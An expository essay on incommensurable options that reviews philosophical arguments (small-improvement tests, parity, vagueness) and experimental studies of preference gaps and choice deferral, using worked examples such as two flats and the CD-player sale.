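# How people decide between incommensurable options, and what AI agents should copy

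## What makes two options incommensurable?

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other but they are not equally good. Such choices usually involve a conflict between values, as when one job pays better and another is more interesting, or one flat is cheaper and another is better located. Philosophers and decision theorists have discussed these choices since the 1950s, partly because the standard theory of rational choice assumes that they never occur. They now also matter to designers of AI agents, which book, buy and choose for people.

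A small example comes from the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017). A diner can have apple pie or lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She tries both. The pie is warm and sweet, the sorbet cold and tart, and neither tastes better. Perhaps, then, they taste equally good? If so, a dollop of whipped cream on the pie ought to decide the matter, since it makes the pie a little better than before. But the diner may reasonably find that the pie with cream still does not taste better than the sorbet. In that case the pie and the sorbet were never equal. (Whether ordinary people judge as this diner does is a question for experiment.)

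The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that the side and the diagonal of a square share no common unit of length. Chang uses it only in this literal sense. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), use it more broadly, because there is no standard umbrella term, to cover every case in which "better", "worse" and "equally good" all fail to settle the comparison. The broad sense suits a study of behaviour, because a person stuck between two desserts has the same difficulty choosing whichever explanation of it is correct. In either sense, options must be compared in some respect, such as tastiness or goodness as a place to live. For example, Paris may be better than Slough for a romantic weekend, but it isn't better in the abstract.

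### The small-improvement argument

A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B. A is better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The two are equal, written A ~ B, when both hold. A ranking is complete if at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for every pair, and transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C. For a person's preferences, ≽ means "likes at least as much as" and ~ means indifference. Indifference here is stricter than the everyday word suggests. An indifferent person likes two options exactly equally, so any improvement to one, however small, makes her prefer it.

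Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ A.
2. A+ ≻ A.
3. It is not the case that A+ ≻ B.

Suppose that A ~ B. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, again by transitivity, which contradicts premise 2. So A+ ≻ B, which contradicts premise 3. Therefore A and B are not equal. Since premise 1 rules out either being better than the other, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, and the ranking is incomplete. Transitivity justifies the step from "A+ is better than A, and A equals B" to "A+ is better than B". Anyone who wants to keep both completeness and transitivity has to reject a premise.

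The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument through Leonard Savage in 1954, Duncan Luce in 1958 and Ronald de Sousa in 1974. The best-known form of the argument is a test that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in 1986. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one.

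The test only works if the improvement is in the respect being compared. Taping a dollar to the plate, for example, makes the pie a better offer but no tastier. If A+ is not better than B, then A and B were not equal. But a result where A+ is better doesn't show that they were equal, because the improvement may have been large enough to move A out of the range where it could not be ranked against B.

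### Two flats

Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats and cares about cheapness and location, each scored out of ten. Flat A scores 8 for cheapness and 5 for location, and flat B scores 5 and 8. To combine the scores, she needs to give cheapness a weight between 0 and 1, and location gets the remainder. Weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all seem reasonable to her, and nothing she knows or cares about gives her a reason to pick one over the others. At 0.4, flat A's combined score is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. The other combined scores are calculated the same way, including those for A+, which is flat A with its cheapness raised to 8.2, and for a much cheaper version of flat A with a cheapness score of 9.6.

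| Weight on cheapness | Flat A (8, 5) | Flat B (5, 8) | Flat A+ (8.2, 5) | Much cheaper A (9.6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.92 | 7.76 |

Flat B wins at a weight of 0.4, flat A wins at 0.6, and they tie at 0.5. A+ is better than A at every weight but loses to B at 0.4. All three premises hold, so the flats are incommensurable. A and B tie in the middle row, but they would have to tie in every row to be equal. If the woman had accepted only 0.5, she would have been indifferent between A and B, and A+ would have beaten B by 6.6 to 6.5.

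She can call flat A better only if every weighting favours it. At a weight of 0.4 on cheapness, A trails by 0.6, and each extra point of cheapness adds 0.4 to its score, so it needs more than 1.5 extra points, which would take its cheapness above 9.5. Every weighting favours B only if A's cheapness falls below 7. Between 7 and 9.5, neither flat is better, and a small discount that keeps A in that range doesn't change this.

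The example follows a general model from Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. Each permissible set of weights gives a ranking that a person may reasonably hold. One option is better than another if it ranks above the other in all of these rankings, and the two are equal if they tie in all of them. If the rankings order them differently, the options are incommensurable.

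The model also allows for degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask who was the greater genius, Einstein or Bach, and then replace Bach with Chopin, Schumann and Salieri in turn. The comparison gets easier at each step, until Einstein is plainly ahead. They measure this by the share of permissible rankings that put one item above the other, and call an item "almost better" when that share is close to one. Flat A beats B in one of the three rankings and A+ beats it in two, so the discount improved the flat's standing against B even though the two remain incommensurable. Choosing by "almost better" is risky, because each comparison in a series can fail on a different ranking and the exceptions add up. The series can even lead back to its starting point, which is impossible for "better" if each permissible ranking is transitive.

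### Is there a right answer to find?

Philosophers who accept that hard choices show this pattern still disagree about what explains it. Their disagreement matters to someone stuck choosing between two flats, because if one is better, she should keep looking for the reason, and if neither is, further search is wasted.

The most hopeful explanation is that a right answer exists but the chooser doesn't know it. On this view, one flat is better or the two are equal, though it may be impossible for anyone to find out which. One weight on cheapness is correct, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are her guesses at it. Andersson and Herlitz credit an explanation of this type to Donald Regan, and its present defenders are called epistemicists.

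Chang designed the dessert case to counter this view. The diner is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact about the sorbet she is missing. If her palate has a margin of error, the cook can add more cream and cinnamon until the improvement is unmistakable. For weightier choices, Chang appeals to practical certainty instead of knowledge. A person can be sure enough that neither of two careers is better to act on that belief, much as she can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights. The argument is persuasive about taste, but applying it to careers is an extrapolation, as Chang more or less grants, and an epistemicist can accept it for desserts without accepting it for careers.

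A more radical case for a hidden ranking starts from language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that every comparative expression obeys one rule: if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song. Applied to "good", the rule implies that no two options are incommensurable, so every small-improvement argument has at least one false premise. In a companion paper, they infer that all agents have complete preferences and that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do.

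Some of their arguments rest on a plausible-sounding principle they call Strong Monotonicity: anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose flat A is incommensurable with flat B across a band of rents, and somewhere in that band A changes from not being a good flat to being one. If B is good, it must be better than A at the rents where A is not good. If B is not good, A must be better than B at the rents where A is good. Either way, the flats are comparable at some rents in the band, contrary to what we supposed. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparable values. The dispute is unresolved, and a principle about the grammar of "more" seems a weak basis for telling the diner that one dessert must taste at least as good as the other.

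John Broome, a moral philosopher, attributes incommensurability to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. The word can be made precise in several ways, and none of them is the correct one. Flat A is better on some of these readings and flat B on others. So there is no definite answer to which flat is better, although on every precise reading either one flat is better or the two are equally good.

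Broome once thought he could prove that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. His proof used a "collapsing principle": if B is definitely not better than A, but it is not definite that A fails to be better than B, then A is definitely better than B. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for holidays and does not otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, but that would require France to be definitely large. In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts the counterexample and argues from gradation instead. A+ seems closer to beating B than A does, and vagueness explains why, since A+ beats B on more of the precise readings. This is a fair objection to treating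 incommensurability as all or nothing, but a weaker one to Hájek and Rabinowicz, whose permissible rankings produce the same gradation without vagueness.

Chang objects, in the same volume, that once someone stipulates that a borderline man counts as bald, there is nothing left to ask. But if a primary school teacher stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, the question of how the two compare in beauty is still open. Almost nothing depends on the answer, so worry about the stakes cannot explain the difference. Defenders of vagueness need to explain why that question remains open.

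Raz's own explanation is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. He adds that some goods are incomparable by their nature. In his view, a person who would weigh a month with her spouse against a sum of money doesn't understand what companionship is. Neither of two incomparable options is better than the other, but a person can still use reason to separate eligible options from ineligible ones, then choose one of the eligible options by an act of will. Raz regards that choice as justified.

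Chang denies that the comparison fails. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* she argues that values need not behave like lengths, where one thing can only be longer than another, shorter or the same. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, in which options are comparable without being better, worse or equal. Her main support is the "chaining argument". A version of flat A so expensive that it scores only 6 for cheapness is clearly worse than B, and so comparable with it. Lowering the rent in small steps eventually raises its score to 8. The argument assumes that one small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, flat A at 8 is also comparable with B, and since it is not better, worse or equal, it must be on a par.

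Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the same structure as the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap, yet enough grains do. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, challenges the easy comparison at the start of the chain. If the poor option is worse in every respect, or its one advantage is trivial, nobody has to trade one value against another to rank it. Later comparisons in the chain do require such trades, and whether those trades are possible was the point at issue. These objections leave parity unproven but don't refute it.

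The difference between incomparability and parity matters a great deal to Chang, who holds in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a choice between two options can be justified if they are on a par but not if they are incomparable. Boot replies that reason is just as unable to guide the final decision when options are on a par. Raz and Chang agree that the woman has not overlooked a better flat, though Chang thinks she can give herself a new reason by committing to one of the flats.

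The model of several permissible rankings gives much the same verdict. A person may reasonably prefer either flat, so there is no uniquely right answer, but some preferences are still wrong. For example, a third flat that scored 7 for cheapness and 4 for location would be below flat A in every permissible ranking, so preferring it to A would be a mistake.

### Look-alikes

Plural values are not enough to make options incommensurable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly states. When flat A scores 9.6 for cheapness, it is better than flat B, even though cheapness and location are just as different as before. The lack of a common unit of measurement is not enough either. No common unit measures both a slice of pie and the achievement of a lifetime, yet the achievement plainly adds more to a life.

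Uncertainty about facts can feel like incommensurability. A tenant who does not know whether the landlord will raise the rent has a good reason to wait for his answer. The woman in the example already has every score, so waiting for more facts of this kind will not help her. Even on the ignorance view, she lacks only the knowledge of how much each consideration counts.

Incommensurability does not depend on how much is at stake. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime France between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces, faced a momentous choice between options that were hard to rank. Two desserts can also be hard to rank, even though the choice is trivial. Cutting off a trapped arm to save one's life is terrible, but it is easy to rank above dying. Regret is not a reliable sign of incommensurability either, because someone who takes two scoops of vanilla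 over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate and still be sure that she chose the better dessert.

People who face incommensurable options tend to put the choice off, pick one at random, use a worse third option as a comparison to help them decide, or talk themselves into preferring one.

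## Do people really have gaps in their preferences?

These habits need explaining only if people are sometimes unable to rank their options, which is hard to establish. Suppose the woman choosing between two flats signs the lease on flat A. She may prefer it, or she may be indifferent and have taken it on a whim. Or she may have a gap in her preferences, meaning that she neither ranks one flat above the other nor considers them equally good, and have signed because she needed somewhere to live. Her choice is the same in all three cases. Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and most of their experiments force subjects to choose, so the results don't clearly show whether someone has a gap.

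Watching her choose again helps only a little. If she takes B next time, she probably had no firm preference, but she could be indifferent or have a gap. The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from a gap. However, someone who ranks the flats may also pass up an improved one if her judgement of them varies from one occasion to the next. An experimenter looking for gaps therefore has to rule out this noise as well as indifference.

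### Asking people directly

The simplest method is to give people the small-improvement test as a questionnaire. In *Hard cases of comparison*, the philosophers Messerli and Reuter (2016) did this with about 400 people recruited online. One group of 99 imagined choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. A comparison group of 97 imagined choosing between two law firms that differed only in name. Each person said whether the first option was better, worse or neither. The philosophers then added two days of holiday to the first option and asked again. Finally, they asked whether the first option was better with the extra holiday than without it.

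In the law-firm group, 92 people at first called neither firm better, and 78 of them switched to the firm with the extra holiday. In the lawyer-and-artist group, 42 people at first called neither career better, and 33 of them still did after the holiday was added. A second experiment compared going out with friends and doing sports, with a dollar as the improvement, and found a similar but weaker result. People evidently treat a choice between law and art differently from a choice between two interchangeable law firms.

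The last question matters because someone who placed no value on two extra days of holiday would also stay at "neither". Of the 33 people who stayed at "neither", only 20 said that the law career with extra holiday was better than the law career without it. Messerli and Reuter describe these 20 as violating transitivity, which is misleading because, as they note, the rule at issue is "negative transitivity". Under this rule, if A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then A+ is not better than A. Complete and transitive preferences always obey it, but preferences with gaps can break it and still be transitive in the ordinary sense, so the 20 were not necessarily reasoning badly.

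Philosophers use drinks and desserts as examples, as well as momentous choices like careers. In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then took 5 per cent off the price of one. Another 161 people named two countries and imagined living in one of them for either one year or 25 years. For them, the improvement was an extra dollar a week. The table shows the results of both papers.

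| Choice | Still "neither" after the improvement | Of these, preferred the improved option to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 33 | 20 |
| Friends or sports | 24 | 17 |
| Two drinks | 21 | 6 |
| Two events | 14 | 3 |
| Two courses of study | 29 | 17 |
| Two countries, one year | 39 | 13 |
| Two countries, 25 years | 42 | 22 |

In the follow-up, the important choices were the only ones in which a majority gave the pattern of answers that philosophers expect, and that majority was slim. The groups were so small that a few different answers would have changed the results, and the difference between one year and 25 years abroad was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. When Reuter and Messerli put the last question on its own to 103 other people, between 85 and 91 per cent preferred the discounted option to the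 same option at full price. Someone who has just said that a discount would not sway her between two drinks may feel that she should keep ignoring it. If so, the low counts for drinks and events understate how many people had a gap.

Across the two papers, about 19 per cent of the people who faced a hard case gave all three answers that the small-improvement argument requires. This is a demanding standard, since it excludes anyone who ranked the two options at the start and anyone for whom the improvement was too large or too small.

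Messerli and Reuter also tried to find out whether the options in such cases are strictly incomparable or only roughly comparable, which they take to include Chang's parity. They asked 71 people who had called law and architecture "neither better nor worse" how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. They reasoned that if the careers are incomparable, no amount of holiday can make one better than the other, so anyone who accepts is choosing the holiday. People who love holidays should then need fewer days. But the number of days, about nine on average, was almost unrelated to how important people said holidays were (r = −0.07), and Messerli and Reuter took this as support for rough comparability.

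The inference is weak. With 71 people, the true correlation could easily be as low as −0.3. More seriously, rough comparability gives the same prediction. The more the woman with the two flats cares about price, the smaller the discount needed to make flat A better. Similarly, people who care more about holidays should need fewer days to leave the range where neither career is better. The question also presupposed that some number of days would be enough, which believers in strict incomparability deny.

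### Paying to wait or to mix

The career choices in these studies were hypothetical, and subjects lost nothing by answering "neither". Economists have tried charging for such answers. In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer had subjects compare lotteries with sure sums of money and let them postpone the choice for a small price. If waiting brings no new information, neither a person who prefers one option nor a person who is indifferent has a reason to pay for it. The range of sums at which a subject pays to wait is therefore the range she apparently cannot rank against the lottery.

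Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that people might pay to postpone a choice for reasons other than a lasting gap in their preferences. A subject may expect her tastes to change, like to keep her options open, or still be working out what she wants. The method does at least show that some people will give up money to avoid choosing. In an experiment with headsets reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), 35 per cent of subjects did so.

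Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let subjects leave the decision to chance instead. Subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours was unknown with a series of lotteries whose known odds of winning steadily rose. In each comparison, they could ask for a random mixture of the bet and the lottery. An indifferent person might well mix, but only at one point in the series, because each lottery is better than the last and she cannot be indifferent between the bet and several of them. Mixing over a range of odds therefore works like a repeated small-improvement test.

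However, some people mix because they like to hedge against unknown odds, which they may do even if they have no gaps in their preferences. To separate the two motives, Cettolin and Riedl measured how much subjects would pay for the mixture. Someone who mixes to hedge should be willing to pay for it, while someone who mixes because she cannot rank the options has no such reason to pay. About half of the subjects behaved as though their preferences were incomplete. The best alternative explanation is that some of them did like to hedge, but not enough to pay for it.

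### Letting people decline to answer

An experiment that pays subjects based on their choices needs a rule for paying those who say "I don't know", and that rule can distort their answers. If a coin decides for them, for example, people who enjoy gambling will say it too often. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this by never paying subjects for the comparisons in which they could give this answer. They told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose for them between two gambles they had not seen. If a subject said "I don't know", the algorithm ignored that comparison. Subjects therefore had a reason to state a preference when they knew it and to say "I don't know" when they did not.

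The gambles' payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. The other paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each of 639 subjects compared each reference gamble with 25 other gambles. They could rank one gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same" or say that they did not know. In a separate part of the experiment, they made the same 50 comparisons but had to choose one of the two gambles.

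About 39 per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so rarely, in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons. Across all subjects, the answer came up in roughly 3 per cent of comparisons. Subjects also seem to have distinguished it from "exactly the same". When a gamble appeared opposite itself, 93 per cent called the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. In other comparisons, subjects tended to report indifference when the gambles had similar pay-outs and a gap when the pay-outs were very different. We would expect this if a gap comes from having to trade a large gain in one respect against a large loss in another.

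Ignorance of the odds explains little of this. Almost half of the subjects were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43 per cent of them reported gaps, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds, 37 per cent still reported a gap. They conclude that most of the gaps come from unsettled tastes, in this case about how much risk to accept. In another treatment they hid some of the pay-outs or wrote them as long sums, and 76 per cent of 200 new subjects said "I don't know" at least once. The increase supports the method, since it shows that people will use that answer when they have reason to. But many of these subjects were missing facts or struggling with arithmetic, so the 76 per cent is not a measure of conflicting tastes.

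Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps that subjects did not report. In 14 per cent of the comparisons where subjects had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when forced to choose. If we count any such reversal as an indirect sign of a gap, 98 per cent of subjects had at least one gap, reported or unreported. Gambles that produced more reversals also tended to be the ones that other subjects more often said they could not rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles.

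The 98 per cent is much weaker evidence of gaps than it looks, because a subject who slipped in just 5 per cent of her answers would have about a 90 per cent chance of reversing herself at least once in 45 comparisons. Subjects did slip in the few comparisons where one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, failing to rank the better gamble higher 11 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random variation in choice could produce the reversals and that their data cannot separate it from unreported gaps. The correlations can't separate them either, because people probably slip more often in harder comparisons.

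The 39 per cent figure is more reliable, though the method has critics. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment rule does not guarantee that subjects do best by answering honestly, and that subjects who would most like a random mixture of options cannot convey this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti reply that subjects stuck to their stated preferences 86 per cent of the time when ordinary payment rules applied, and that hardly anyone reported distrusting the algorithm.

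### Ruling out complete preferences

Halevy and colleagues tested for gaps indirectly, by working out what people with complete preferences could do and then looking for behaviour outside those limits. Their 218 subjects, all students in Toronto, saw pairs of shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each of the two bets, left and right, a subject compared the bet with a lottery for the same prize and stated a lower and an upper bound on the lottery's chance of winning. She preferred the bet if the chance was below the lower bound and the lottery if it was above the upper bound. In between, a coin toss decided which she got, though she could avoid the toss by setting the two bounds equal. Finally, she chose between the two bets directly or mixed them in any proportion.

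Suppose she states bounds of 45 and 55 per cent for both bets. When the lottery has a 55 per cent chance of winning, she chooses a coin toss between the left-hand bet and the lottery over the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the toss must be at least as good to her as a 55 per cent lottery. The same goes for the toss involving the right-hand bet. An even mixture of the two tosses gives her a half chance of the lottery and a quarter chance of each bet. Because one of the shapes is larger, an even mixture of the bets wins half the time, whichever shape it is. Her overall chance of winning is therefore halfway between 50 and 55 per cent, or 52.5 per cent.

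Halevy and colleagues assume that if two options are each at least as good as a third, then so is any mixture of the two. Economists call such preferences convex, and they include those of people who like to hedge. On this assumption, our subject must find a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, which is absurd. The same reasoning gives a general limit. If u_L and u_R are the upper bounds for the two bets, then

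½ × [(u_L + u_R)/2 + ½] ≥ min(u_L, u_R).

A person with gaps can break this limit without absurdity. She accepted the coin toss because she could not rank the bet against the lottery, and that does not commit her to thinking the toss was at least as good.

In 59 per cent of rounds, subjects gave a single number for each bet, and nearly all of these rounds fitted the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In the other 41 per cent, they gave at least one range. In 43 per cent of the rounds with a range, or about one round in six overall, no complete and convex preference could explain the answers. About 73 per cent of subjects gave such answers at least once, and 42 per cent did so in three or more of the twelve rounds. These figures are meant as lower bounds, because a person with gaps may behave like someone without them.

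However, the upper bounds alone broke the limit in only 18 per cent of the rounds with a range, and in 8 per cent when Halevy and colleagues kept only subjects who had passed three easy checks and left those checks out of the count. More often, the bounds clashed with the final choice. For example, a subject might prefer the right-hand bet to any lottery with odds below 55 per cent, yet put only 70 per cent of her weight on that bet when choosing between the two. Carelessness could produce this sort of clash more easily than a wide pair of matching ranges. But the violators took longer over their answers than other subjects did, and people who did well on a quiz about the rules gave inconsistent answers nearly as often as the rest.

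The experiment by Halevy and colleagues is also limited because one of the shapes really is larger. They chose a task with a correct answer because everyone prefers more money to less, so any gap must come from uncertain beliefs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preferences can be incomplete, but its options are not incommensurable in the way two careers or two desserts are. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles are closer to that, because their subjects had gaps even when they knew the odds.

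### Selecting several options at once

The experiments so far rely on what people do with two options. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) instead looked for a pattern across many menus. Subjects saw 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards and could select as many options from each menu as they liked. Half of the subjects could also put off a choice at a small expected cost.

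An early draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), explains how the rewards work. At the end, the computer draws one menu and the subject makes a final choice from it. If she chooses an option she selected earlier, she gets it along with her full cash payment. If she changes her mind, she loses some of the cash. If she had selected everything on the menu, she gets an item at random. Selecting everything is therefore safe for someone who is indifferent, but risky for someone who likes one option less than the others.

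A person who selects two options may be indifferent between them or may have a gap in her preferences. Gerasimou separates the cases with two models of choice. In the first, a person selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise puts off the choice. Selecting both options then means she is indifferent, and putting off the choice means she has a gap. In the second, a person selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats, so telling the cases apart requires larger menus. If she is indifferent between A and B, any new option that beats one also beats the other, so she stops selecting both. If she has a gap, a new option can beat A but not B, as a slightly improved version of A does, so she stops selecting A but can still select B.

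A third model assumes ordinary complete preferences. Gerasimou measured how closely each model fitted each subject's 50 decisions and counted a subject as explained if the best one came close enough. In the latest version of the paper, about 55 per cent of subjects are explained, 33 per cent by complete preferences and 22 per cent by incomplete preferences. In the 2024 version, which reports on 273 subjects, nearly two-thirds of the incomplete group show both indifference and gaps, in different parts of their rankings.

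This is the clearest evidence that one person can have both and treat them differently. But 45 per cent of subjects fit none of the three models well. Some may have been picking the first few cards that seemed good enough. The two models with gaps also extend the model without them, and the extra freedom may help them fit choices that are merely noisy.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | What counts as a gap | Share of people |
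|---|---|---|
| Messerli and Reuter, both papers | All three answers in the small-improvement test | 19% |
| *Choice, deferral, and consistency* | Paying to put off a choice | 35% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Mixing over a range of odds, but not paying for it | About half |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying "I don't know" at least once | 39% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying so or reversing a stated preference at least once | 98% |
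| Halevy and colleagues | Going outside the limits for complete, convex preferences at least once | 73% |
| Gerasimou | 50 decisions that incomplete preferences fit best | 22% |

Much of the spread comes from how researchers count. A person needs only one "I don't know" in 50 comparisons to be counted in Nielsen and Rigotti's 39 per cent, whereas Gerasimou requires a consistent pattern over 50 menus. The rates are lower when counted by decision instead of by person, at about 3 per cent of comparisons for Nielsen and Rigotti and one round in six for Halevy and colleagues. A longer experiment would raise the share of people who ever show a gap, even if no one became less decisive.

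Whether people admit to a gap also depends on what they lose by admitting it. Nielsen and Rigotti describe experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for any subject who said "I do not know", and only about 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision. In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, subjects could say they were unsure but still had to name the point at which they would switch from one option to the other. Saying they were unsure did not affect their pay, and 87 per cent said it. People also have to notice a gap before they can report it or pay to avoid a choice. They can mix without noticing a gap, but they may also mix for unrelated reasons.

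The options differ as well. A gamble for a few dollars has two possible pay-outs and one obvious conflict, between safety and the chance of a larger prize, while careers differ in dozens of ways. So we can't assume that 3 per cent is the rate at which people get stuck in life, or that the answers about law and art are typical of ordinary shopping.

### Could it all be noise?

The strongest alternative to gaps is that people have complete preferences but read them imprecisely. In the example of the two flats, suppose the woman's true weight on cheapness is 0.5, but on any given day it may feel like 0.4 or 0.6. She always prefers the discounted flat A to the original, but on days when the weight feels like 0.4, she prefers flat B to both. Over several days, her answers look the same as those of someone who regards all three weights as reasonable at once. The only difference is that she has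 a definite answer at each moment and the person with a gap does not.

Reversals and inconsistent choices are therefore poor evidence of gaps. Declining to answer is better evidence, since someone who feels a definite preference has no obvious reason to abstain. It is not conclusive, because a person may know that her judgement is inconsistent and prefer not to rely on it. Messerli and Reuter argue that if people merely have trouble telling which option they prefer, improving one option should settle the choice. But two days of holiday a year is a tiny difference compared with that between being a lawyer and being an artist, and a person could easily misjudge the value of a career by more than those two days are worth.

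Direct evidence points both ways. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the main explanations of why people mix their options. He found that stochastic choice, meaning choice with a random element, accounted for most of the mixing and incomplete preferences for only a small share. Halevy and colleagues, by contrast, attributed 30 per cent of the rounds in which subjects mixed the two bets to incomplete preferences, 38 per cent to convex preferences and 32 per cent to indifference.

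They also tested a model in which people randomise because they find it hard to be decisive. In this model, the difficulty depends only on how firmly a person commits to an option, not on what the options are. A subject who gives a single number for one bet is willing to be decisive over a difference of one percentage point in the odds, so she must find it very easy to be decisive. She should then never give a wide range for another bet. But many subjects gave single numbers in some rounds and ranges in others, and the ranges averaged about 27 percentage points.

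Two pairs of shapes in the same experiment provide the best evidence that noise does not explain all of the gaps. One pair was squares and the other was rectangles with almost exactly the same areas. Subjects picked the larger square 58 per cent of the time and the larger rectangle 55 per cent of the time, so the two tasks seem to have been about equally hard. But subjects could judge the squares by one side, while one rectangle may be both taller and narrower than another. With the squares, half of the subjects put both bets at exactly 50 per cent and 32 per cent gave a range. With the rectangles, only 18 per cent put both bets at 50 per cent and 54 per cent gave a range. If imprecise perception were the only source of doubt, the answers should have been similar for both pairs. Instead, subjects were more often unable to rank the bets when they had to weigh height against width.

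## When do people put off a choice?

A woman who cannot rank two flats can defer the choice by waiting, looking at more flats, staying where she is or asking a friend to decide. Psychologists have long seen deferral as a natural response to a hard choice. In a favourite story, the economist Thomas Schelling found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there.

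In the story, the delay comes from conflict between the two encyclopedias. Experiments in the 1990s seemed to confirm that conflict makes people put off choosing, but much larger replications have since cast doubt on those experiments.

### One bargain or two

The best-known of these experiments are in Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In one, people imagined passing a shop with a one-day clearance sale of CD players. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the models. One group saw only a popular Sony for $99, well below its list price. Another group saw the Sony and a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, also a bargain. The last group saw the Sony and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

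| On sale | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and better Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

More people waited when there were two bargains than when there was one. Tversky and Shafir found the same with student flats. More people preferred to wait when there were two flats, with different rents and distances from campus, than when there was one.

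This should not happen if people maximise value. Suppose each person assigns a value to the Sony, to the better Aiwa and to waiting, and picks the option with the highest value. Adding the Aiwa cannot lower the value of the best player on sale, so anyone who would buy the Sony if it were the only player on sale should still buy one of the two. The share of people who wait therefore cannot rise.

The argument assumes that waiting is worth the same in both cases, but it may not be. A second bargain may suggest that more are coming. Information is also worth more to a shopper with two close candidates, since it could change which one she buys. Either effect could make a shopper who maximises value wait.

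### Close rivals and painful trade-offs

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tried to separate these explanations. Students imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. For each, they saw either one attractive product or the same product next to a second one. On average, 59 per cent chose to buy when they saw only one product, compared with 48 per cent when the second was equally attractive and about 73 per cent when it was clearly inferior.

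It made almost no difference whether the two attractive products differed on two features or on four. Dhar counted this against the conflict explanation, because more trade-offs should mean more conflict. Dhar instead proposed that people hesitate when no option has a decisive advantage, since a slight change of mind could then reverse their choice.

To address the worry about hidden bargains, Dhar had 300 other students look through the same five products before they saw a smaller selection, so that the selection gave them no new information about what was on the market. An equally attractive rival still raised deferral by 12 percentage points, and an inferior one lowered it by 19. In a further study, 30 students thought aloud as they chose. Those who deferred between two equally attractive products expressed about as many favourable thoughts about one as about the other (2.6 and 2.4 on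 average), while those who made a choice expressed more about the product they chose (2.6, compared with 1.4 about the other).

Even taken at face value, these results do not show that the products were incommensurable. Dhar used a group's average ratings to establish that two products were equally attractive, but an individual student might have ranked them easily, been indifferent or had a gap in her preferences. Dhar does distinguish indifference from indecision, but none of the studies tested for the difference by slightly improving one of the products.

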